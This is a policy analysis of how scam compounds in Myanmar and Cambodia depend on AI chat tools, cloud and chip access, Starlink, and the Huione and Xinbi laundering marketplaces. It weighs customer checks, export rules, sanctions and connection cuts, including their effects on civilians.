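The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry*, published in June 2026, reports that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars from fraud, based on payments that the blockchain analysts TRM Labs traced at the news agency's request. Nobody knows how much they would have earned without the software. The sum is small for this industry. If each worker brings in the $350 a day that officials assume, a single compound with 1,000 workers takes in about $128 million a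 year. TRM Labs probably found only some of the buyers, or only some of their wallets.

The experience of one former worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, helps show what the software does for a scam company. He was trafficked from India to Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, which no one could do by hand in so many languages. His targets included a tailor in Kurdistan and a dairy farmer in Georgia.

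After the reporters shared their findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had been supporting online scams. OpenAI has not said whether the accounts belonged to individual workers or to software companies. Losing three workers' accounts would barely affect the scams, but three software companies' accounts might have served thousands of workers.

### What the developer sees

Suppose a worker in Myawaddy wants to send a compliment in Polish and types it in Burmese into a program like KT. The program sends the text to the vendor's server, which adds instructions and forwards it to OpenAI with the vendor's API key, a password that identifies the account to charge. The reply comes back the same way.

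OpenAI can see the text, the API key, the vendor's payment details and the address of the vendor's server, but not the worker's device, the compound's internet connection or the scam boss's crypto payment to the vendor. Requests from other compounds, and from any honest exporters who bought the program, arrive under the same key. The clues that exposed scam centres in OpenAI's investigations, such as staff rotas and victim lists in one account, may never appear together. A vendor can add another layer between itself and OpenAI by buying access from a cloud company that resells the model. Dify, the platform behind SCRM Champion, can also filter data before it reaches the model.

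But the same arrangement lets the developer cut off all of a vendor's customers at once by revoking the vendor's API key, instead of closing workers' accounts one by one. The cutoff lasts at least until the vendor finds a new supplier. To do this, the developer has to know what sort of company holds the key.

Di Girolamo recommends that developers verify identities before they grant API access. KT would fail the simplest check, because a search of Singapore's company registry finds no such company, but HiSeven would pass, because it had a real registration, a named chief executive and a famous partner. Catching HiSeven would require also checking what the customer sells. Its public face hid its link to 007TG, but shared website records revealed it, and 007TG openly advertised products for evading platform bans.

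A duty to check the customers' customers would go further. The vendor would have to record who its users are, attach a separate code to each user's requests so that the developer could ban one user without banning all of them, and keep records for inspection. Similar rules exist for hardware. Under a rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2026, exporters who want to ship certain advanced chips to China must confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access to them (Mayer Brown, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that the company receiving the chips must run its own strict customer checks.

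Relying on an intermediary's customer records works tolerably when the intermediary owns a data centre it could lose. A software vendor that earns its income from scam bosses will invent the records, and the developer would have to audit them or treat missing ones as grounds for closing the account. Honest vendors would bear most of the paperwork. A sensible compromise would be to ask little of small customers and much more of those that send large volumes of chat or translation.

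American law does not yet require any of this. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that officials in Washington have asked technology companies to help cut off scammers voluntarily. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told the reporters "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have begun to penalise companies that do too little to prevent scams. China's Ministry of Public Security has proposed a law aimed at those who supply online criminals, which could apply directly to companies like 007TG. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but Di Girolamo points out that it does not explicitly cover the tools that scammers build on top of ordinary models.

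### How much computing a compound needs

Controls on computing power are based on the assumption that their targets need a lot of it. A rough calculation shows how much a scam compound would use if a model handled every message.

A compound with 1,000 workers, each handling 50 chats a day with 40 messages per chat (counting both sides), would handle 2 million messages a day. If the model reads 1,500 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and recent conversation for each message and writes 50, the compound would use 3.1 billion tokens a day. This would be a busy compound, with each worker handling a message every 22 seconds through a twelve-hour shift.

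In 2025 OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o was $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the compound would pay $7,500 a day for reading and $1,000 for writing, or $8.50 per worker. That is about 2% of the $350 each worker is supposed to bring in. Assuming an equally capable model now costs a tenth as much, the daily bill would fall to $850, or 85 cents per worker.

Whether the model costs less than labour depends on how much text it processes. If food, a bed, guards and a small wage cost an assumed $20 a day per worker, the model looks cheaper even at the 2025 price, yet insiders said then that trafficked labour cost less than the API. One likely reason is that a chatbot running a romance by itself needs access to weeks of conversation. If it reads 10,000 tokens before every reply, the 2025 bill rises to $51 a day per worker, well above the assumed cost of labour.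 At a tenth of the price it would be about $5, so the insiders could have been right in 2025 but wrong by now.

Customer checks could force fraud companies to buy access from a criminal reseller at a markup. At ten times the list price, the simple version would have cost $85 a worker in 2025, a quarter of the assumed income. At the lower price, the same markup would bring the cost to only $8.50, which most companies would pay.

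A scam company could also run an open-weight model on its own or rented machines. If all the traffic comes in twelve hours, the machines must process about 72,000 tokens a second. Assuming that a server with eight AI chips processes 10,000 tokens a second, mostly input, the compound needs eight servers, or 64 chips. Real speeds vary a great deal with the model and the chip. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the compound needs 72 servers, or 576 chips.

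The Commerce Department drafted and then withdrew an export rule in early 2026 that would have put orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in its lightest category, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Even the pessimistic estimate for a compound falls within that category, and older, weaker chips would probably be good enough for translation. Controls meant to stop a rival from training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips for months, would miss a compound of this size. A threshold low enough to catch eight servers would also catch universities, hospitals and many ordinary companies.

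On the same assumptions, the 300,000 people the UN counts in such operations would need about 19,000 chips. An order that size from one buyer would stand out, but the chips would be split among hundreds of separate companies.

At the 2025 API price, one compound's traffic would cost about $255,000 a month, and a developer could reasonably be expected to know by name a vendor that served ten such compounds. The vendor could split the traffic over many accounts or several developers, but that takes work, and developers can look for accounts that share payment details. So checks on API customers may be feasible even though the amount of computing involved is far too small for chip controls.

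### Cloud rules, chip controls and bills

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Of the American proposals, this one comes closest to what a fraud investigator would want. BIS announced it in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) and listed fraud among the risks that such checks address. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that the companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers identified their own customers, and to report certain transactions involving large AI models.

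The proposal would also have let Commerce prohibit or restrict cloud sales to particular foreigners, or in jurisdictions it found to be sources of abuse, according to *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024). This power resembles the one to cut a foreign bank off from American banks, and it is the only compute measure here that could put pressure on a host state's rulers. But restricting sales to a whole country, like blocking ChatGPT there, would mainly affect ordinary businesses.

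Comments closed in April 2024, but Commerce has not made the rule final, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for reporting large training runs. But a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still cites the 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, which called for customer checks. Those checks, the part of the proposal that might help against fraud, therefore still have a legal basis.

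Even if finalized, the proposed rule would leave two gaps. It would apply to companies that rent out servers and storage, so a vendor that only buys access to a hosted model might not be covered. It would also apply only to American providers and their resellers, while CloudSeven's website listed Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the cloud companies it worked with.

Chip controls have moved much faster because American policymakers worried that Chinese companies were renting the chips they could not buy, a concern unrelated to fraud. Such renting was still legal in May 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power in new data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited some of this, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it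 would not enforce the rule (Reuters, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*).

A replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, according to BIS (2026). Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

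Myanmar is under a US arms embargo, so the rule could in principle cover a fraud company based there. But eight servers are unlikely to count as "significant", and the company can rent through a firm registered elsewhere. HiSeven was a Singapore company with a Malaysian founder. The new licences for Singapore would make it harder to build a data centre there but would not stop such a company from renting a few machines in one.

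Two bills in Congress address the same concern. The House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* showed it still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. The more modest Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Those reports could help fraud investigators if Commerce passed them on, but the sponsors wrote the bill with China's access to chips in mind.

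### Deepfake and voice services

Customer checks are more likely to work for services that imitate a particular face or voice. These companies don't have to judge whether a customer is a fraudster from a few lines of chat, which can look as innocent as a compliment in Polish. A request to clone a voice comes with a recording of a real person, and the company can require that person to read out a random sentence before it makes the copy. It can refuse anyone who won't. A face-swapping service can do something similar with a live camera.

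The substitutes are also more expensive. A company without deepfake software has to hire human models for its video calls, and even one, at the pay advertised in Pakistan, costs many times as much as a worker's monthly share of the tokens at 2025 prices. Live video and convincing speech need more specialised software than translation does, so there may be fewer suppliers to check.

The weakness of this argument is that the suppliers who matter may be criminals themselves. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Burns Koven (2026), of the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, described a Chinese-language underground market that sells deepfake and voice-cloning tools alongside social media profiles, lists of targets and money laundering. These sellers will not ask customers for consent forms. The syndicates' own software teams can also supply face-swapping tools, and free ones run on a single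 good computer.

Customer checks would still work if the underground products depend on a few legitimate companies, as KT and SCRM Champion appear to depend on OpenAI. Such dependence is more plausible for synthetic voices, which commercial services sell through APIs, than for synthetic faces. Di Girolamo took apart tools for chat, translation and staff monitoring. Someone would have to do the same with the deepfake programs sold in these markets to find out which companies, if any, could switch them off.

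## Starlink and the internet supply of Myanmar's compounds

Cutting a fraud company's internet connection would stop all its work at once, whereas banning its ChatGPT accounts takes away only one tool. Outsiders have tried to cut the connection several times on Myanmar's border with Thailand since early 2025. Thailand cut the cables, and then SpaceX, the American company that runs the satellite internet service Starlink, began disabling dishes, but the compounds kept getting back online.

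### Who holds the border

The Karen National Army, the militia that hosts Shwe Kokko, also protected KK Park, the most notorious compound on the border. Another armed group, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), holds land farther south that includes the Tai Chang and Deko Park compounds, according to the Associated Press's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

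On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the DKBA's commander-in-chief, General Saw Shwe Wah, and Colonel Saw A One, who oversees security at Three Pagodas Pass, a crossing into Thailand. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026) reports accusations that the DKBA guards compounds and permits them to operate, and that its members have taken part in violence against trafficked workers. The colonel reportedly owns a plantation where fraud companies work and has made contracts for scam operations himself. Khaosod English's *U.S. Sanctions Thai Company Tied to Myanmar Scam Operations* (2025) describes the US allegation that a DKBA brigadier general set up Tai Chang with Trans Asia, a company that fronted for Chinese criminal investors.

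The Record reports that the Karen National Army's leaders also earn money by selling utilities to the compounds. An armed group that sells utilities gains customers whenever an outside supplier stops serving the compounds.

The Treasury had already sanctioned the DKBA and four of its leaders on 12 November 2025. The commander at the time, Saw Sein Win, conceded that some individuals might have been involved but called the action a "blanket accusation", according to Mon News' *US Action Is a Blanket Accusation, Says DKBA*. Saw Shwe Wah replaced him a month later, and according to the Treasury the group was still guarding compounds a year on. Sanctions freeze assets in the United States, and a militia commander probably has few there.

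### From Thai cables to satellite dishes

The border compounds used to get their electricity, mobile signal and internet from Thailand. In February 2025 the Thai government cut off power, fuel and internet. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that the internet cut covered five zones that hosted compounds. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a crackdown that began the same month freed about 7,000 workers, but that a senior Thai police official said up to 100,000 people might still be working in the compounds.

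Starlink needs only a dish with a clear view of the sky. The Japan Times reported nearly 80 dishes on a single roof at KK Park. International Justice Mission, an American anti-trafficking charity, counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some compounds also installed solar panels. Using satellite images, C4ADS found that 14 of the 21 compounds it examined around Myawaddy had built or expanded during 2025.

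Thailand's action explains only part of this growth. Starlink was already common in the compounds by February 2025, and ten of the twelve months in the charity's comparison came before the cut. But people interviewed by the Stimson Center linked the wider use of Starlink to the loss of Thai lines, so the cut probably sped up a change that had already begun.

### The 2,500 kits

On the morning of 16 October 2025, Starlink users in Myawaddy, Shwe Kokko and Wawlay lost their connections, according to Mon News' *Starlink internet disrupted along Myawaddy border areas*. Four days later Myanmar's state media announced an army raid on KK Park, where soldiers seized about 30 sets of Starlink equipment. On 21 October Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, wrote that the company had disabled more than 2,500 kits "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". She gave no date, as The Record's *SpaceX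 disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes, but the outages suggest that SpaceX acted before the army announced its raid.

The kits disabled "in the vicinity" could include many that belonged to neighbours. Users near the compounds also lost their accounts, some shortly after emails about verification checks. The number of disabled kits is close to the 2,492 connections counted in April, but a connection is not the same as a kit, and nobody knows how many of the disabled kits belonged to fraud companies.

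Kinetz (2025) found in *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams* that two compounds were still using Starlink in December. A worker at Hengsheng Park 4 told her that three of his company's Starlink units had stopped working but a fourth still ran. A man held at Deko Park said the service there was still working. The Associated Press gave SpaceX the location of both sites and got no reply.

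The army's crackdown was just as incomplete. The government said it had demolished 413 buildings at KK Park by 13 December, but satellite images from 4 December showed most of the compound's buildings wholly or partly intact. About 1,500 workers left through official channels in Thailand, out of a workforce estimated in the tens of thousands. One Filipina worker said her company had moved dozens of staff, their computers and the Wi-Fi equipment to a nearby compound so it could restart quickly.

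In the next joint action, which began on 18 May 2026, the Scam Center Strike Force spent four days working with SpaceX, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. US authorities had set up the strike force the previous November. Police from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Thailand also took part, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results*. Together they disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) also reports 63 arrests and more than $3 million in frozen cryptocurrency, about what 1,000 workers bring in over nine days at the assumed $350 a day each.

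Meta's summary also mentions "thousands" of disconnected Starlink kits, but as the result of SpaceX's continuing efforts. The figure may therefore include the 2,500 from October, and it does not show how many kits SpaceX cut off in May.

### What the phones in the compounds revealed

In June 2026 the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE published the most detailed evidence on how the compounds get online. Their investigation, which also exposed the AI chat tools, examined 202,013 connections from devices at Tai Chang, Deko Park, KK Park and a new compound near Hpakalu. International Justice Mission had obtained the data, which came from the advertising industry and covered several periods between February 2025 and January 2026. Each record included a device's coordinates and its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The reporters looked up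 which company held each address.

Companies registered in the United States, including Cogent, AT&T, Oracle and DigitalOcean, carried one connection in five. No other country outside the region had nearly as large a share.

American companies did not necessarily supply a fifth of the internet access inside the compounds. Scammers often route their traffic through American cloud servers to hide their location before connecting to Facebook or WhatsApp, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions* (2026). A phone on a local cable can then appear under Oracle's address. The finding is still useful because a cloud company can close a server that hides scammers, whoever supplies the cable.

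The sample is also limited to devices that share their location, and it counts a phone many times if the phone connects often. The reporters removed devices known to be committing advertising fraud, but they warn that others may remain. The commercial data can't show what any connection was for.

The investigation's other main finding was that devices at 13 or more of 25 sites in Myanmar used Starlink addresses between 1 March and 1 June 2026. All 25 sites had appeared or grown significantly since October 2025, and reporters checked them against satellite images. The other 12 may have used Starlink too, because the data cover only a sample of devices. The period ended two weeks after the May operation began, so the data are a fair test of the October cut but show little about the later one.

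Phone activity is better evidence of displacement than the new buildings are. International Justice Mission found that some devices active at KK Park shortly before the raids were active at Hpakalu in January 2026, so at least some of the same people, or their phones, had moved. The raid and the demolition probably did more to move them than the Starlink cut, which had not emptied Deko Park.

### Back to cable

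SpaceX went much further on 2 July 2026, when it began restricting terminals that had been abroad too long or were outside their authorised area, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. Under the new policy, a terminal goes offline after 30 days outside the country where its owner registered it. Resellers had been buying and activating kits in countries where Starlink has a licence, such as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and taking them into Myanmar, where it has none. An unlimited roaming plan had kept them working there.

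This seems to have driven some compounds off Starlink, which the October cut had failed to do. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reported in August that fraud companies in DKBA territory had stopped buying kits. A resident said a paid-up connection could "barely support two phones". The companies had switched to fibre-optic cable that ran from Myawaddy through the village where the DKBA has its headquarters to compounds at the foot of Mount Mulayit. Some locals suspected the line crossed Thai territory, but the reporters could not confirm it.

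The account relies on a few local sources, and other compounds may still use Starlink. If the account is right, the fraud companies replaced a US supplier with a cable that the DKBA can tax or cut. That may have raised the rents, R in the inequality p × L > R + K, which the cut-off should have reduced.

### Civilians on the same link

Myanmar's military-appointed government has cut phone and internet services in more than 40% of the country's townships, according to Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). People there use Starlink to run clinics and schools, receive money from relatives abroad and warn each other of air strikes. A campaign coalition of 255 civil society groups estimates that SpaceX's disconnections affect more than 13 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, though it is hard to know how many of them have lost all access. Athan, a Myanmar free-expression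 group, estimates that more than a fifth of the country's Starlink devices lost service between June and October 2026.

On 7 November aircraft bombed a school and nearby homes in a village in Kani Township, in the Sagaing region, killing 11 people, including four children. A resident told Radio Free Asia that local resistance forces had received a tip about the attack, but that the warning did not reach the village in time because the village had no Starlink connection. About a month earlier, another village was warned and evacuated, and nobody died. Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, describes a similar failure at the Maw Chi tungsten mine on 1 September. According to a rebel commander, five people died there after SpaceX disconnected a terminal in the warning system. Both accounts come from people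 on one side of the war, and a working connection might not have saved everyone, but losing one could plausibly lead to deaths in this way.

The fight against fraud is only one reason for these cuts. SpaceX told some aid workers that it was trying to disconnect scam centres under pressure from Washington, but publicly it has cited only regulatory compliance. Myanmar's telecoms authorities have also lobbied against unauthorised connections, which their opponents use. DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reports that the November shutdowns reached Rakhine, Chin and Kachin states, all far from the compounds on the Thai border.

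Scarcity also favours the fraud companies. Before they switched to cable, they paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht (roughly $3,000 to $9,000) for a kit that normally retails for about 30,000 baht. If one dish serves 20 workers who each bring in $350 a day, together they take in $7,000 a day, so even the most expensive kit costs less than a day and a half of revenue. A village school cannot afford those prices. At one school run by the resistance government, 40 of the 270 pupils have already dropped out of online lessons.

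The US State Department says it wants to preserve access for people with legitimate uses. Aid groups have heard rumours of an official list of approved users, but nobody seems to know how to join it.

### Voluntary enforcement and the Funnull sanctions

SpaceX can see where its Starlink terminals are, and a charity with commercial phone data could identify compounds that used them, so finding the dishes was not the main difficulty. The October cut showed that SpaceX could also disable kits in a particular area, but it was largely free to choose when and how often to do so. Sascha Meinrath's remark that facilitating scams costs American companies nothing applied to internet access as much as to AI. The Associated Press found no evidence that any of the companies had broken the law.

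The Justice Department obtained warrants in November 2025 to seize Starlink terminals at compounds. But these warrants do little once traders bring in new terminals, often with the tacit cooperation of the armed groups at the border checkpoints. Resale also weakens the sanctions that bar American companies from dealing with the DKBA, because a Starlink account may be in the name of a trader in Indonesia.

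Washington has used compulsion against a different kind of supplier. On 29 May 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, and its Chinese administrator, Liu Lizhi. Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. The Treasury linked the company to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, and to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims. The sanctions meant that American companies risked penalties if they dealt with Funnull, but the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in July 2025 that Liu still had accounts with Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. The sanctions also did not name Funnull's customers, so they could look for another host.

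Sanctions suit a company like Funnull, because few honest customers depend on it. Starlink is the most widely used internet provider in Myanmar, so it needs a narrower rule. The Stimson Center recommends that SpaceX regularly disable kits at known compounds, working with police and with groups that track the sites. A law could make that compulsory by giving a provider a few days to act after an agency sends it a compound's coordinates, and fining it if it ignores the notice. The law would also need a quick appeal process for clinics, schools and aid groups. If it punished only the failure to disconnect, providers would be safest cutting off whole regions, as SpaceX has done without any such law.

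A duty on SpaceX would not affect the cable to Mount Mulayit. Only whoever sells the connection in Myawaddy, the DKBA, or Thailand (if the line does cross its territory) could cut it off.

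## Cutting off Huione Group, a laundering hub in Cambodia

A fraud company that finds a new internet connection still has to turn its victims' stablecoins into money it can spend. For several years, many fraud companies in Southeast Asia relied on Huione Group of Phnom Penh to do this. In 2025 the United States moved to shut Huione out of the dollar system, which tested whether outsiders can block a financial chokepoint inside a host jurisdiction.

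### What Huione did

Huione started around 2014 as a currency exchange and later added insurance, property and cryptocurrency. The fullest official account is *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which polices money laundering. Huione Pay was a licensed payment company with eight branches in Cambodia, some of them in the fraud centres of Poipet and Sihanoukville. It exchanged cryptocurrency for cash, although the central bank had banned payment firms from dealing in it since 2018. Huione Crypto ran an exchange and issued a stablecoin. Huione Guarantee, renamed Haowang Guarantee in October 2024, ran the guarantee marketplace on Telegram.

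Criminals can't sue when another criminal cheats them, so the marketplace sold them a form of insurance. Launderers had to leave a deposit before trading there, and if one vanished with a fraud company's money, the marketplace could compensate the company from that deposit. Other merchants sold stolen data, fake investment websites, and the tear gas, electric batons and electronic shackles that compounds use on their workers. Huione responded to reports of this trade by saying that "detention equipment" did not necessarily mean human trafficking.

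RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, by Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic, describes close links between Huione and Cambodia's ruling family. China treats Huione as a subsidiary of Prince Group, Chen Zhi's conglomerate, and in April 2026 Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China after Chen Zhi. North Korean hackers also used Huione. FinCEN traced at least $37.6 million from their thefts to it, and found that a North Korean with deep ties to the country's foreign intelligence service regularly met a Huione Pay official in person.

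Estimates of Huione's size come mostly from blockchain-analysis firms, which identify the wallets a business controls and add up the transfers. Elliptic counted at least $31 billion through the marketplace and $103 billion through Huione Pay. Chainalysis had put the marketplace at $49 billion by mid-2024. The marketplace figures probably differ because the firms made different choices about which wallets to include and whether to count the same money both coming in and going out. Transparency International U.S. (2026) sensibly treats such private estimates as "directional rather than definitive".

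FinCEN gives a much smaller figure of at least $4 billion in illicit money between August 2021 and January 2025. It itemizes less than a tenth of that, mainly about $300 million from online scams, and the rest is based partly on information it has not published. The $4 billion is best read as the amount FinCEN could identify as criminal, while the firms' totals include every payment they could see.

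### The finding and the rule

Section 311 lets the US Treasury cut a foreign institution off from American banks without first convicting anyone. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that exercises this power, needs only "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the institution is a primary money-laundering concern. It must consult the State and Justice departments and weigh the institution's role in laundering against its legitimate business. It can also name a whole jurisdiction, which in Cambodia's case would affect every bank in the country.

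After making its finding about Huione on 1 May 2025, FinCEN had to choose among five "special measures". Four require American institutions to collect more information about transactions or account holders. FinCEN concluded that these would fail because Huione's customers hid behind shell companies and its payments passed through several layers of accounts. It chose the fifth, a ban on correspondent accounts, the accounts one bank keeps at another to make payments it can't make itself.

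FinCEN (2025) published the proposed rule on 5 May and gave the public until 4 June to comment. It received eight comments, five of them off topic. Lawyers for Huione Pay asked for more time and got 14 days. They argued that the company was independent of Huione Group and had hired an American consultancy to repair its controls. They gave no evidence that it was independent and asked for a further extension, which FinCEN refused. Another commenter wanted the ban to cover any company Huione might set up to replace itself, but FinCEN thought the existing wording was enough. The final rule came out on 16 October and took effect on 17 November, six and a half months after the finding.

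Huione had no American branch or account at an American bank, so it reached the dollar system through nested accounts, using a foreign bank that had dollar access of its own. Suppose a fraud boss uses Huione Pay to buy a $1 million flat in Dubai. Huione instructs its bank in a third country to make the payment. That bank keeps its dollars at a New York bank, which it asks to pay the seller's bank. The dollars therefore move across the books of a New York bank that has never dealt with Huione.

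Under the rule, the New York bank must screen these payments for Huione's name. If it has reason to believe that a foreign bank serves Huione, it must tell that bank not to give Huione access to the account. If the payments continue, it must act to stop them, and may have to close the foreign bank's account. The foreign bank therefore has to choose between keeping Huione as a customer and keeping its own access to dollars, and almost any bank would drop Huione.

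The ban works only if banks recognise Huione. American banks have to catch only transfers that name Huione or refer to it in a way their usual software would detect, so a payment from an unknown shell company would probably pass. The tactics that led FinCEN to reject the four information measures therefore weaken the ban as well. The rule covers banks, brokers and mutual funds but not cryptocurrency exchanges, and a stablecoin can move from one wallet to another without any bank. The ban mainly affects the last stage of laundering, when Huione or its customers want dollars in a bank account.

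The burden on American firms is light. FinCEN expects about 129 of them to be affected and estimates that each will need four hours to add a Huione company to its existing checks. It has no comparable estimate for Huione's customers in Cambodia, some of whom may have been ordinary savers.

### From Huione to Tudou and Xinbi

Telegram removed Huione's marketplace long before the ban took effect. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* dates the removal to 13 May 2025, twelve days after FinCEN's finding. Telegram closed thousands of channels, and Huione announced that the marketplace was shutting down. The finding may have prompted Telegram to act, although Elliptic had also been tracing the marketplace's sales.

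Huione had prepared for this. It had bought a 30% stake in a smaller marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. It now sent its merchants there. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that they moved immediately and that by 23 June Elliptic considered the gap filled. Huione's other businesses also remained active. The analysis firm Global Ledger found that more than $10 billion in the stablecoin Tether passed through Huione wallets between 1 May and 17 June, or roughly $200 million a day.

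Telegram had also banned Xinbi Guarantee, a rival marketplace, on 13 May, but Xinbi opened new channels. When asked why it left these alone, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around limits on sending money abroad. Some people do use these markets that way, but Robinson says Xinbi is almost entirely devoted to online scams.

By the end of 2025 the trade was larger than before the bans. *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that Elliptic estimated Tudou and Xinbi were together enabling close to $2 billion a month in laundering and other sales.

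The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reports that Tudou then stopped trading in its public Telegram groups around the turn of the year, although its gambling operations continued. Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese police pursuing Prince Group and its associates. Tudou had survived for seven months after Telegram closed Huione's marketplace, and the Section 311 rule did not name it, so Chinese police probably did more to close it than the US ban did.

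Xinbi was the main survivor, and the analysis firms disagree about its size too. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Guarantee* (2026) gives its total up to late March 2026, and TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives the total in September.

| Business | Period | Volume | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | 2021 to May 2025 | At least $31 billion | Elliptic |
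| Huione wallets | 1 May to 17 June 2025 | Over $10 billion in Tether | Global Ledger |
| Tudou and Xinbi together | Late 2025 | Nearly $2 billion a month | Elliptic |
| Tudou | Until its halt | $14.6 billion | Elliptic |
| Xinbi | 2022 to March 2026 | $24.2 billion | TRM Labs |
| Xinbi | Between April and September 2026 | $35 million a day | Elliptic |
| Xinbi | 2022 to September 2026 | $24 billion | Elliptic |
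| Xinbi | 2022 to September 2026 | Over $36 billion, with $17 billion of inflows | TRM Labs |

TRM Labs' larger totals seem to count money both entering and leaving Xinbi. They rose by about $12 billion between March and September 2026, or $70 million a day. Half of that matches Elliptic's daily figure of $35 million, so the gap between the two firms' estimates may be smaller than it appears.

In 2026, Xinbi handled $35 million a day, or about $1 billion a month, roughly half of what it and Tudou had handled together a few months earlier. Some of the missing trade may have moved to the dozens of smaller marketplaces that Robinson mentions, and some merchants may now deal with customers they already know without paying for a guarantee. Still, the halt at Tudou seems to have reduced the visible trade for a time, whereas removing Huione Guarantee caused only a brief dip.

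The United States sanctioned Xinbi on 9 September 2026, six months after Britain. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) also names the companies behind Xinbi's messaging app, SafeW, and its payment app, XinbiPay. Xinbi had begun moving merchants to SafeW in June 2025, a month after Telegram's first ban. This time American prosecutors obtained a warrant for the Telegram channels, and Telegram banned Xinbi again. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that more than 4,600 vendors had been selling there the week before. Robinson told Reddick that he expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but that the sanctions would make this very difficult.

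### Huione Pay becomes H-Pay

Cambodia's central bank revoked Huione Pay's licence by March 2025, after months of press reports about Huione and two months before the US agency FinCEN issued its finding. But in June the bank listed a new payment company, H-Pay, as licensed. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) sets out the evidence that H-Pay was the same business.

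By November 2025, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione's at Huione's headquarters and several of its branches. A journalist who called a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. H-Pay also took over Huione's branch in a compound called #8 Park, where the managers made H-Pay compulsory for payments. In December depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Huione, and a note in Chinese on the headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". By then H-Pay had removed the laurel wreaths from its logo, which had looked very similar to Huione's.

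The run on H-Pay came within weeks of the US ban taking effect and about two months after the sanctions on Prince Group. Either measure could have frightened depositors, and nobody has separated their effects. The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence on 10 April 2026, when Chen Zhi was already in Chinese custody.

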